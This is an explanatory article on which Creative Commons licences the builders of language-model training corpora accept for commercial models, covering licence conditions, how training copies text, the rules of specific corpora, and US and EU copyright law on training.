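# Which Creative Commons licences are treated as safe for training commercial language models, and why

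## What do the Creative Commons licences allow, and where does training copy text?

Creative Commons licences are standard permissions that let the owner of a text tell everyone in advance how they may use it. They matter to developers of language models because a model learns to write from a *training corpus*, a very large collection of text, and copyright protects much of the web writing that usually fills it. Some developers train only on text whose licence they believe permits it, but they disagree about which licences do. Their disagreements concern a few phrases in the licences and the points at which training copies a text.

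Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights to copy, distribute, display and adapt it. These rights arise automatically once the author has put the work on paper or in a file. They cover the way the author expresses something, but not the underlying facts or ideas. *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026), by Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the licences, uses *Star Wars* as an example. Its owners can stop others from selling their own version, but they can't stop others from telling different stories about people fighting in space. Material not covered by copyright is in the *public domain*. The copyright may have expired, the law may never have protected the material (as with documents of the US federal government), or the owner may have given up the rights.

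A licence is a copyright owner's permission to do something that copyright reserves to them, usually on conditions. Without one, a user must ask for permission or rely on a *copyright exception*, a legal rule that allows a use without permission, such as fair use in the United States. Where an exception applies, the user doesn't have to meet a licence's conditions. A Creative Commons licence offers permission to everyone. The owner keeps the copyright and can stop distributing the work at any time, but cannot withdraw the permission from people who already rely on it. A user who breaks the conditions loses the permission, but regains it by fixing the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

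### Four conditions, six licences

Creative Commons builds its licences from four conditions. *Attribution* (BY) requires anyone who shares the work to credit its creator, keep the copyright and licence notices, link to the original where practicable and mark any changes. *ShareAlike* (SA) requires anyone who shares an adaptation to release it under the same licence, a later version of it, or another licence Creative Commons has approved as equivalent. *NoDerivatives* (ND) forbids sharing adaptations. *NonCommercial* (NC) allows use only for purposes "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation", as defined in Creative Commons' *BY-NC-SA 4.0 Translation Worksheet*, a working copy of the licence for translators.

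All six licences include BY, and three also include NC. A licence cannot have both SA and ND, because SA sets the terms for sharing adaptations and ND forbids sharing them. Having SA, ND or neither gives three combinations with NC and three without. The grid follows the order of Creative Commons' *About CC Licenses*, from least to most restrictive.

| Licence | Commercial use | Sharing of adaptations |
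|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Yes | Yes, on terms that leave recipients able to comply with CC BY |
| CC BY-SA | Yes | Yes, under the same or a compatible licence |
| CC BY-NC | No | Yes, for non-commercial purposes |
| CC BY-NC-SA | No | Yes, for non-commercial purposes and under the same or a compatible licence |
| CC BY-ND | Yes | No |
| CC BY-NC-ND | No | No |

The full name of each licence includes a version number. Creative Commons published the current version, 4.0, in November 2013 and recommends it over all earlier ones. Text under version 3.0 or older still circulates, some of it under national editions worded to fit one country's law.

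### CC0 and the Public Domain Mark

Creative Commons also has two public domain tools that are not ordinary licences. One of them, CC0, is a waiver. An owner who applies it to a work gives up all copyright and related rights in it, as far as the law allows, and anyone may then use the work for any purpose without giving credit. Some legal systems do not let authors give up certain rights, such as moral rights, which protect an author's personal connection to the work. Where the waiver fails, CC0 operates as an unconditional licence to the public. Even with this fallback, no legal instrument can remove every copyright interest in every country, according to Creative Commons' *CC0 FAQ*.

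The Public Domain Mark is a label indicating that a work has no known copyright restrictions anywhere. A library might put it on a scan of an eighteenth-century sermon. The Mark has no legal effect, so if the library is wrong, the text is still under copyright. According to Creative Commons' *CC0 PDM comparison chart*, anyone with the relevant knowledge may apply the Mark, while only a rights holder may apply CC0. CC0 does change a work's legal status, but it affects only the rights of the person who applies it. Someone who puts CC0 on another writer's essay does not waive that writer's rights, and Creative Commons does not guarantee that whoever applied CC0 owned the work. Creative Commons also advises against using the Mark on works that are out of copyright in one country but still protected in another, which can happen with older books because copyright terms differ between countries.

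### The definitions of Share and Adapted Material

Two defined terms determine when most of the conditions take effect. One is *Share*. Under the 4.0 licences, people share a work when they give the public access to it in a way that needs permission under copyright or similar rights, such as reproduction, public display, performance, distribution or importation. Sharing also includes making material available so that people can reach it "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them", which is copyright lawyers' wording for putting something online.

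*Adapted Material* is material, itself subject to copyright or similar rights, that someone has made from or based on the licensed work, with the original "translated, altered, arranged, transformed, or otherwise modified in a manner requiring permission". The licence has no test of its own for how much change makes an adaptation; that depends on the applicable copyright law. Users may make the technical changes they need to use the work in any medium or format, such as moving text from a web page into a plain file, and those changes alone never produce Adapted Material. These definitions don't mention trained models, and whether a model can be Adapted Material is disputed.

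Creative Commons explains in its guide to AI training that the BY, SA and ND conditions apply only when someone shares the work or an adaptation with the public, whereas the NC condition applies to every use that needs permission under copyright. The licences' wording fits this reading. A CC BY-ND licence allows a user to "produce and reproduce, but not Share, Adapted Material", so a reader may translate an ND essay and keep the translation private. An NC licence limits private copying, as well as sharing, to non-commercial purposes.

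The short summary of CC BY-ND on the Creative Commons website states that the licence permits no derivatives or adaptations, and the guide to AI training also describes ND as a ban on creating derivative works. The legal text, which is the licence itself, bans only sharing them. Developers can therefore reach different conclusions about what the licence allows, depending on whether they rely on the summary or the legal text.

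### Free to read, openly licensed, permissively licensed

An article on a website without a paywall is free to read, but copyright protects it as it would a printed one. Unless the owner has added a licence, visitors have no general permission to republish it.

The technical meaning of *openly licensed* comes from Open Knowledge's *Open Definition 2.1*, a standard for open data and content. Under it, a licence is open only if it irrevocably allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the work for any purpose, including by selling it. The licence may still require credit, and may require people who redistribute the work to do so under the same or a similar licence. CC BY and CC BY-SA meet the standard. NC licences fail because they restrict sale and the purposes for which a work can be used, and ND licences fail because they do not let people distribute modified versions.

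A *permissive* licence requires no more than attribution. CC BY is open and permissive. CC BY-SA is open but not permissive, because anyone who shares an adaptation must use the same or a compatible licence. Wikipedia is the best-known body of text under CC BY-SA.

The three descriptions don't always apply together, even within a single document. Anyone can read the papers on the preprint server arXiv free of charge, but each author chooses the licence for the full text, and some of the available licences are not open. arXiv releases all abstracts under CC0. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a training corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text that includes every arXiv abstract but only some of the papers.

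### One web article on its way through training

Suppose a local historian publishes an article about a canal on a personal website under CC BY-SA. If a developer trains a language model on it, someone may copy the article at up to six steps: the download, the cleaned copy, the training run, the published dataset, the released or hosted weights, and the output. The first three take place on machines the developer controls. The other three make something public, though exactly what is disputed.

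The first step is the *download*, in which a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them, stores a copy of the article. Often the developer takes the page from an archive instead of crawling the web. Kandpal and colleagues, for instance, processed 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. If the historian's article stays online for years, it may appear in several snapshots, so the developer can end up with more than one copy.

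The developer strips menus, footers and other clutter from the downloaded page to make the *cleaned copy*. A 2025 court order describes this stage in detail in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a group of authors sued the developer of the Claude models for copying books. According to the order, as quoted by the law firm Finnegan, Anthropic removed headers, footers, page numbers and repeated passages, then turned each cleaned book into a "tokenized" copy, in which numbers stand for short sequences of characters. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), reports that the authors also alleged copying at an intermediate point, when engineers put together "data mixes". A web article needs much the same cleaning and tokenizing before a model can learn from it.

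In the *training run*, the developer uses the tokenised text to set the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains weights using the function 2x + 5, whose parameters are 2 and 5. Changing them to 4 and 7 gives a different result for the same x. A modern model has billions of such parameters, which start as random numbers. The training program gives the model some text, measures how well it predicts, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models of 7 billion parameters each, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The run makes further copies of the text. In the *Bartz* order, the court noted that Anthropic's tokenised books "were then copied repeatedly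 during training". After the run, the model usually does not access the corpus again.

Some developers then release the corpus as a *published dataset*. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, released the eight-terabyte Common Pile in raw and filtered versions. If the canal article is in such a dataset, anyone can download it word for word. The dataset as a whole often has a *collection licence*, which is easily mistaken for a licence on the contents. The web corpora Dolma and FineWeb, for example, carry a licence called ODC-By, which covers the compilation but not the documents inside. The historian's article stays under CC BY-SA whatever licence the dataset carries.

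A developer can offer a model's weights for download (*released weights*), as Kandpal and colleagues did, or keep them on its own servers, where the public sends in questions and receives replies (*hosted weights*). Neither arrangement hands over the article as a file, but the weights may hold parts of it through *memorisation*, which is a model's storing of training text closely enough to reproduce it. Creative Commons, in its 2026 brief, describes memorisation as generally uncommon and unintended by developers. It is also hard to measure, because the only way at present to tell whether a model has memorised a text is to find outputs substantially similar to it, according to the organisation's guide to AI training. The court in *Bartz* assumed without investigation, for the purposes of one motion, that each fully trained model retained "compressed" copies of the books.

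The *output* is the text the model produces for a user. If a user asks about the canal, the model might give the year it opened, which is a fact, or repeat a paragraph in the historian's own words, which is expression. Creative Commons calls the second case regurgitation and notes that developers can install filters to make it rarer. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude had given infringing text to any user. A chatbot can also repeat the article without having been trained on it, if the product looks up web pages when a user asks a question and gives their text to the model with the question. This practice, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes a new copy of the page when the user asks, and the Copyright Office's 2025 report discusses it separately from training.

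## Which licences do corpus builders accept?

Developers who filter their training text by licence mostly accept public-domain and CC0 text and exclude text under the NonCommercial licences. They disagree about BY-SA, and one group takes only some CC BY text. None of the five corpora compared below clearly accepts BY-ND text, although a large archive of biomedical papers lists BY-ND among the licences that allow commercial use. These choices determine whether developers can train a model on Wikipedia and how many scientific papers they can include.

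### Five training corpora

The ALEA Institute, a nonprofit that works on legal and ethical AI, applies the strictest rule to its KL3M corpus. In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) accept works that copyright never protected, such as US federal documents and court opinions, and works that have since entered the public domain, including CC0 works. For everything else, they read the licence or terms of use to check whether it allows commercial use and derivative works, whether it imposes ShareAlike duties, whether a developer can realistically give credit, and whether it forbids scraping or machine learning.

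CC BY is the only Creative Commons licence that can pass this check, and only where giving credit is practical. Their example is the European Union, a single body that a developer can credit for a very large number of documents. They never take BY-SA, BY-ND or NC text, because they believe a commercial model could not meet the conditions of those licences.

KL3M has more than 132 million documents. Its builders give the legal basis of 15 datasets, 12 of which are free of copyright. The other three are company filings with the US securities regulator, the EU's Official Journal and UK legislation. Even with a written protocol, including UK legislation took judgement. Bommarito and colleagues write that the UK's Open Government Licence restricts computational analysis in ways that would complicate training, yet they include UK legislation under that licence as compatible with CC BY.

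The Dutch research organisation TNO leads the development of GPT-NL, a Dutch and English language model funded by the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. Its developers want companies to be able to use it commercially. The public part of its training text, described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), has about 523 billion tokens, of which 36 billion are Dutch. The developers accept public-domain, CC0 and CC BY text, but exclude BY-SA and BY-ND because the law might treat a model as a derivative work of its training text. That rules out Wikipedia, so they generated 1.3 billion tokens of Dutch sentences from facts in Wikidata, a CC0 database. They also trained GPT-NL on about 25 billion Dutch tokens that news publishers and other partners licensed to the project, but they do not release this text.

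Kandpal and colleagues also accept BY-SA, because they take every licence that meets the Open Definition. Their team, from universities, the AI company Hugging Face and nonprofit laboratories, built the Common Pile to test whether public-domain and openly licensed text is enough to train a good model. Its 7.6 terabytes come from 30 sources and include 4.8 terabytes of code, 1.2 of government and legal text, and about 0.5 of wikis. The team excludes text written by language models that were trained on unlicensed data, whatever the text's own licence. The GPT-NL team, by contrast, uses models to rephrase and translate text whose source it can trace.

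KL3M is less than half that size, at 3 terabytes. Kandpal and colleagues say it relies almost entirely on government documents because it excludes BY-SA. That can be only part of the explanation, because GPT-NL also excludes BY-SA but its corpus includes 48 billion English tokens of open-access science. KL3M's restriction on CC BY probably matters more, since scientific papers have many authors to credit.

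The German Commons (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) follows the same standard as the Common Pile. It contains 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources, collected for training open German language models. Almost half of the text is news, mainly from historical newspapers. The datasets that its builders label CC BY-SA, including Wikipedia, total roughly 6 billion tokens, or under 4 per cent of the corpus. Accepting ShareAlike text therefore added little to the corpus's size, but it supplied most of the encyclopaedic writing.

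Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs, is the largest of the multilingual corpora here, with about 2 trillion tokens in 50 collections. It includes public-domain books, CC BY transcripts of YouTube videos, Wikipedia and open-source code. Its exact licence rule is less clear. Kandpal and colleagues describe the licences it allows as similar to their own, which would exclude NC and ND, but they add that it does not keep the licence of every document. Bommarito and colleagues report that even a cursory look turned up a significant amount of copyrighted or restrictively licensed text. When Gienapp and colleagues applied stricter licence and quality criteria to its German part, it shrank from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. They do not report how much each set of criteria removed, so the drop is not a measure of mislabelled text.

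### The rules side by side

Developers also borrow a classification from PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical articles. The archive's *PMC Article Datasets* divides its reusable articles into three groups. "Commercial use allowed" contains CC0, BY, BY-SA and BY-ND articles, "Non-commercial use only" contains articles under the three NC licences, and "Other" contains articles with a custom licence or no machine-readable Creative Commons licence.

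Li (2026) applied a stricter rule than that grouping in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*. Li adapted an existing model with 4 billion parameters to read reports of medical trials, training it on articles from PubMed Central. For the public version, Li used only CC BY, CC0 and public-domain articles, which left 1,431 of the 2,657 training articles. Li also trained a version on all 2,657 articles but kept it private, because the law is unsettled on whether a developer may release such a model under an open licence.

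| Rule set | Public domain | CC0 | BY | BY-SA | BY-ND | NC licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Li's released model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Common Pile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| German Commons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Common Corpus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |
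| PubMed Central, commercial group, December 2020 | Not listed | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| PubMed Central, commercial group, 2026 | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Li's filter covered only the last stage of training. Li started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model whose original training text Li did not choose, and did not check the licences of the research abstracts used in an intermediate stage. The phrase "trained on permissively licensed text" can therefore describe only a small part of what a model has learned from.

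### How PubMed Central's commercial group grew

PubMed Central first divided its bulk downloads by permitted use in August 2016, to help users follow the licences. One set was for articles that companies could use, and the other was for non-commercial purposes only. In December 2020, according to PubMed Central's *Text Mining Collections*, the commercial set included only articles with a machine-readable CC BY or CC0 licence. The non-commercial set was for articles with a non-commercial restriction or without machine-readable Creative Commons terms. An article clearly labelled BY-SA or BY-ND fitted neither description.

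In September 2021 PubMed Central announced the present three groups and placed BY-SA and BY-ND in the commercial-use group. It said it wanted to make the datasets easier to use, but did not specifically explain the change for these two licences. The change matches the licence texts, since neither ShareAlike nor NoDerivatives restricts commercial use. But a developer who downloaded the "commercial" articles in 2020 and again in 2022 got two legally different collections under almost the same name.

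The folders are now gone. PubMed Central finished moving its datasets to a new cloud service in August 2026, and users must now select articles by licence themselves. For commercial reuse, PubMed Central's *Accessing PMC Article Datasets Using Amazon Web Services* suggests a search for the same four licences, plus all the author manuscripts that PubMed Central distributes. It describes these manuscripts, the versions that researchers deposit after peer review, as available for commercial reuse regardless of licence. Their default terms allow text mining and any use consistent with fair use, but they are not a Creative Commons licence. A developer who uses the suggested search unchanged will therefore collect articles that none of the training corpora above would accept on their licence alone.

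PubMed Central groups articles by how they may be reused in general, not by whether they may be used to train models. For example, a company may reprint a BY-ND article unchanged in a brochure, whether or not it may train a model on it. PubMed Central also tells users that they are "directly and solely responsible" for complying with copyright.

The grouping has nevertheless spread to other datasets. One collection of PubMed Central articles on Hugging Face repeats PubMed Central's three groups in its access terms. To get the files, users must agree to check each article's licence before using it, which leaves the decision about training to them.

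### Six documents under seven rules

The results below show how the table applies to particular documents, based only on their licences and the seven rules now in force. A builder might still reject a document for its language or quality.

KL3M includes a 168-page handbook for loggers that the US government published in 1951. All six training rules admit a federal report like this as public-domain text. PubMed Central's commercial group has no category for public-domain works, so a federal report without a CC0 label would go under "Other", and a developer who relied on the commercial group would miss it.

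The CC0 record, a Wikidata entry recording that Willem-Alexander holds the title Prince of Orange, is the only one of the six documents that passes under all seven rules.

A paper under CC BY is acceptable under six rules but would probably fail KL3M's, because a developer would have to credit every paper's authors separately across the whole corpus. KL3M's list of datasets includes no collection of scientific journals.

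The rules of the Common Pile, the German Commons, Common Corpus and PubMed Central's commercial group admit a Wikipedia article under CC BY-SA, but those of KL3M, GPT-NL and Li exclude it. The rules would split the same way on the local historian's canal article.

Only PubMed Central's commercial group includes papers under CC BY-ND. No builder who wrote a rule for training clearly accepts ND text. A developer who cites the commercial group as a reason to train on these papers is relying on a classification made for another purpose.

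The corpus builders all leave out papers under CC BY-NC because they want companies to be able to use the resulting models. PubMed Central puts these papers under "Non-commercial use only".

### What commercial developers state

LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the South Korean company LG, grades data by legal risk instead of listing acceptable licences. Its *Data Compliance* has seven classes, from A-1, with virtually no risk of a dispute, to C-2, the riskiest. Under the criterion of whether a licence exists, public-domain data and data the owner has licensed for commercial use belong in A-1. Data licensed only for research, personal or other non-commercial use falls between A-2 and B-2. Data with an unknown licence falls between B-1 and C-1, and data whose owner forbids its use, particularly for AI training, goes into C-2.

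On this scale, NC text usually ranks above a web page with no licence, though the corpus builders would refuse both. LG says that fair use or a text and data mining exception might cover data of unknown status, but it considers the uncertainty riskier than a known restriction.

A separate score, weighted at 10 per cent, covers the right to modify the data. It runs from 5, for full freedom to change the text and make derivative works, to 1, for a ban on all changes. LG AI Research names the ND licences as a prime example of a restriction on modification and says they explicitly prohibit changes to the original. That matches the short summary of CC BY-ND but not the legal text. The lowest mark would take only 0.4 of a point off a five-point total, so ND lowers a dataset's grade without excluding it. None of the five licence criteria covers ShareAlike. LG calls its standards "neither absolute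 nor final", and they are better read as a way of ranking risks than as a rule for what goes into a corpus.

NVIDIA has treated a NonCommercial restriction on training data as applying to the finished model. Its NV-Embed models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that search software can compare passages, were trained partly on MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset meant for non-commercial research. NVIDIA released NV-Embed-v2 under CC BY-NC 4.0 and directs commercial customers to a paid service. *The Commercial Tax* (2026), a paper about search benchmarks, quotes a company representative saying that NVIDIA could not declare the model commercial because it had used non-commercial datasets. Under this approach, which is compatible with the corpus builders' rules, a developer may train on NC data but does not offer the resulting model for commercial use.

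Developers can also commit to a rule through outside certification. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that began work in January 2024, certifies companies whose generative models use no copyrighted work without a licence. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be covered by a contract with the rights holder, in the public domain worldwide, owned by the developer, or available under "an open license appropriate to the use-case". The same conditions apply to any outside model the developer builds on or uses to generate training text. Companies pay a submission fee and then an annual fee of $500 to $6,000, depending on revenue. Fairly Trained reviews each certificate every year.

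The phrase about open licences does not mention any specific Creative Commons licence. It clearly rules out NC text for a commercial product, but whether it allows BY-SA text is open to interpretation. Fairly Trained announced at its launch that it would not certify models that rely on fair use or a similar copyright exception, because that reliance is a sign that rights holders have not consented.

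### How many commercial models skip these filters

The available evidence suggests that nearly all leading language models are trained on unlicensed text. Bommarito and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that practically all existing large language models use copyrighted material without consent or an explicit licence. They were promoting an alternative, but Kandpal and colleagues also describe training on enormous quantities of unlicensed text as typical. Neither group counted models, so these are judgements of the field rather than survey results.

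Fairly Trained's record supports this. Its first nine certified companies made images, music or singing voices. In *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, its founder told Scientific American that no large language model then available could qualify, nor could many of the largest AI companies. In March 2024 Fairly Trained announced five more certified companies, whose products included a language model.

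In December 2025, Fairly Trained's list of certified models and companies had 13 entries. Eleven were for music or soundscapes, one was for changing voices, and KL3M was still the only one for language models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were absent. Certification is voluntary, so a company's absence does not prove that it trains on unlicensed text. But a developer whose legal defence is fair use could not be certified, and Bommarito and colleagues note that some model providers were already using that defence.

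## Does training need the licence's permission at all?

A licence matters only where copyright law requires permission for what a developer does with the text. If a copyright exception covers training, a company can train on a NonCommercial article without breaking the licence, because it doesn't need the licence's permission. Whether an exception covers training depends on the country, on how the developer got the text and, in the United States, on the facts of each case.

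### Creative Commons' two steps

Creative Commons tells developers to ask first whether copyright requires permission for what they want to do, and to look at the licence's conditions only if it does. If permission is needed, the attribution (BY), ShareAlike (SA) and NoDerivatives (ND) conditions apply only to sharing, while the NonCommercial (NC) condition applies to every copy, shared or not.

Section 2(a)(2) of the 4.0 licences provides that the licence has no application where "Exceptions and Limitations" cover a use, and that the user then need not follow its terms. "Exceptions and Limitations" covers fair use, fair dealing and any other copyright exception. Section 8(a) adds that the licence must not be interpreted as restricting a use that would be lawful without it. Version 3.0 has a clause to the same effect.

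The developer may need the licence's permission for some copies of the historian's canal article and not for others. If a copyright exception covers the download, the cleaned copy and the training run, the CC BY-SA licence has no bearing on those copies. The exception may not cover publishing the corpus, though, in which case the developer would need the licence and would have to meet its conditions, including crediting the historian.

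If no exception applies, a company may still make the three private copies of CC BY-SA text, because the licence allows commercial use and the company has shared nothing yet. The same is true of CC BY and CC BY-ND. Under an NC licence, a company building a commercial product would infringe copyright with the first download, so for the private copies, an exception matters most for NC text.

Andrés Guadamuz, a copyright scholar, argues on the blog TechnoLlama that the licences hardly apply to training. He reasons that a developer who trains on a copy extracts statistics from it and shares nothing, so the conditions on sharing never take effect. The argument is weaker for NC-licensed text, because the NC condition also covers private copies.

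Creative Commons also publishes stricter advice for developers who want to follow the licences whether or not the law requires it. It says they should credit their sources, for instance by linking to the training dataset, and release a model built on SA text under the same licence. If the corpus includes NC text, every stage from copying to release must be non-commercial. They should leave out ND text altogether. Creative Commons warns that following this advice is likely to lead to "overcompliance". The corpus builders' rules are much closer to this advice than to the two-step analysis.

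Creative Commons believes copyright should usually allow training, though courts have been less definite. In *Should CC-Licensed Content be Used to Train AI?* (2021), it argued that training should be non-infringing by default if the developer had lawful access to the works. In *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025), it told authors that copyright often permits training, so choosing a stricter licence is not an effective way to prevent it.

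### Fair use in the United States

US courts decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Under the first factor they favour *transformative* uses, which do something new with a work instead of substituting for it. By January 2026, Creative Commons counted more than 50 US lawsuits against AI developers. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on language models within two days of each other and disagreed about the most important factor.

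In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered each kind of copying separately. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Alsup held that training Claude on books was a highly transformative fair use, and that scanning a purchased book to replace the paper copy was also fair use. But he held that fair use did not excuse the pirated copies, which Anthropic had kept as a general library whether or not it trained on them. He contrasted them with the scans behind Google Books, which Google and its partner libraries had taken great care to secure.

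Anthropic then settled the claims over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the files. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. The sum is better understood as the price of taking books from pirate sites than as a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material, as Mills calls it, because Alsup had already held that the training itself was lawful. The settlement covers only past conduct, gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's fair use ruling.

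In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence. He thought training on protected works without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing text and reduce demand for the originals. Lawyers call this *market dilution*. Alsup had dismissed the same concern, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books.

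The U.S. Copyright Office had accepted the market dilution theory a month earlier, in its 2025 report on generative AI training. It concluded that building a training corpus involves copying covered by copyright, so a developer needs permission or an exception such as fair use, which depends on the facts of each case. The Office thought non-commercial research was likely to be fair if the model's outputs don't reproduce the works, and commercial copying from pirate sources was unlikely to be fair if the model competes with the originals and licences are reasonably available. It also said that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer but not decide the case. The Office issued the report as a pre-publication version, and courts do not have to follow it.

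An appeals court first ruled on AI training and fair use on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool on material drawn from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Headnotes are editors' short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. In February 2025, as the ABA Journal reported, Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld that decision.

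The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and stressed that it did not concern generative AI. That caution was reasonable because, as Jahner (2026) noted before the ruling in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Ross's tool did not generate text, headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and Ross competed more directly with Westlaw than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do with the owners suing them.

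Lawyers nevertheless disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that it reaches widely. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the *merger* doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. If so, copyright did not protect many of the headnotes, and the court did not need to consider fair use for them.

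Mills takes the ruling to mean that training is not fair use where a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Bibas had relied on harm to a potential market for AI training data, but Alsup and Chhabria had refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm. Chhabria objected that the argument is circular, since an owner can always claim to have lost the fee for the use in dispute. If Mills's reading prevails, fair use will cover less training as more publishers sell training licences.

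None of these cases was about Creative Commons text, and the licensing argument would be stronger for some Creative Commons licences than for others. An owner who has put an article under CC BY already lets companies use it for free and would struggle to show a lost fee, but one who has chosen an NC licence may sell commercial permission separately and so has a market to lose. A developer that relies on fair use therefore faces more legal risk when it trains on NC text than on CC BY text.

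The Third Circuit held in *ASTM v. UpCodes* in April 2026 that a website had probably made fair use of technical standards by republishing them word for word after lawmakers incorporated them into building codes. The court reasoned that the site was telling people what the law is. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the decision depended on the standards body failing to prove that the site was taking its market. Chhabria's ruling for Meta depended on a similar gap in the evidence, and a developer cannot know in advance what evidence of harm a future plaintiff will bring.

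### The EU's two exceptions

The EU has no general fair use defence, but its 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for *text and data mining* (TDM). The directive defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends. Both exceptions require lawful access to the text, which includes access to pages that anyone can read online for free.

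| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, for scientific research | Anyone, for any purpose |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes |
| How long copies may be kept | For as long as research needs them, including to verify results | For as long as the mining needs them |
| Contract terms that forbid the mining | Unenforceable | Not addressed |
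| Publishing the copied texts | Not covered | Not covered |

Luth (2024) explains in *The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence* that a copyright exception takes precedence over the terms of a Creative Commons licence. Luth identifies three lawful ways to train on Creative Commons text in the EU: research bodies can use Article 3, other developers can use Article 4 unless the owner has opted out, and anyone can follow the licence.

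The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs (Article 53(1)(c)). They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these two duties. Spichtinger, who studies open science, notes that the opt-out duty applies even to providers based outside Europe.

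The duties took effect in August 2025, with a voluntary code of practice to help companies meet them. The EU's AI Office promised that it would not act until August 2026 against signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, is now considering whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models. The Hungarian news publisher Like Company sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Google had used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and had reproduced them in Gemini's answers. The Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, including whether training reproduces the articles in the legal sense and whether the TDM exception permits it.

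Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser on the case, gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges to reject the two training questions as inadmissible. In his view, there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of press publications, which is what the publisher's right covers. He also concluded that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves articles to answer a user.

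The opinion discusses the training questions anyway, in case the judges want to answer them. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, finds that training involves reproduction, both in preparing the text and in the training itself. Szpunar then interprets the TDM exception and finds nothing that calls for a different reading in the three-step test from international copyright treaties. That test requires an exception to be limited to special cases, not to conflict with normal exploitation of the work and not to unreasonably harm the owner. This favours developers, but Szpunar describes some of these views as provisional. The opinion separately considers whether the trained model itself contains copies, a question that courts in Munich and London have answered differently.

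Scholars disagree on the same points. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio (2026) argues that training is not reproduction as such, because the model encodes statistical patterns rather than protected expression, and that Article 4 would cover any temporary copies. Another article about the case, *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, argues instead that the three-step test rules out the TDM exception for generative uses, because a model's output can replace the works it was trained on. Szpunar's opinion is closer to Bonadio's conclusion, though not to the claim that no reproduction takes place. The judges have not yet ruled, and if they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they won't decide the training questions in this case.

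### Is a Creative Commons licence an opt-out?

Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved, "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means", the right to mine the work. If a Creative Commons licence counted as this kind of reservation, Article 4 would no longer cover much of the text that corpus builders now reject, and their filters would matter more legally.

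The form of a Creative Commons licence is unlikely to stop it from reserving rights, because many web pages carry the licence as a tag that software can read. Courts have disagreed about whether a written statement is enough. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*, a legal commentary, contrasts a Hamburg court that was willing to accept a reservation in ordinary language with an Amsterdam court that looked for a signal machines can follow. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg also took the stricter view, asking whether software could have acted on the reservation when the copying took place.

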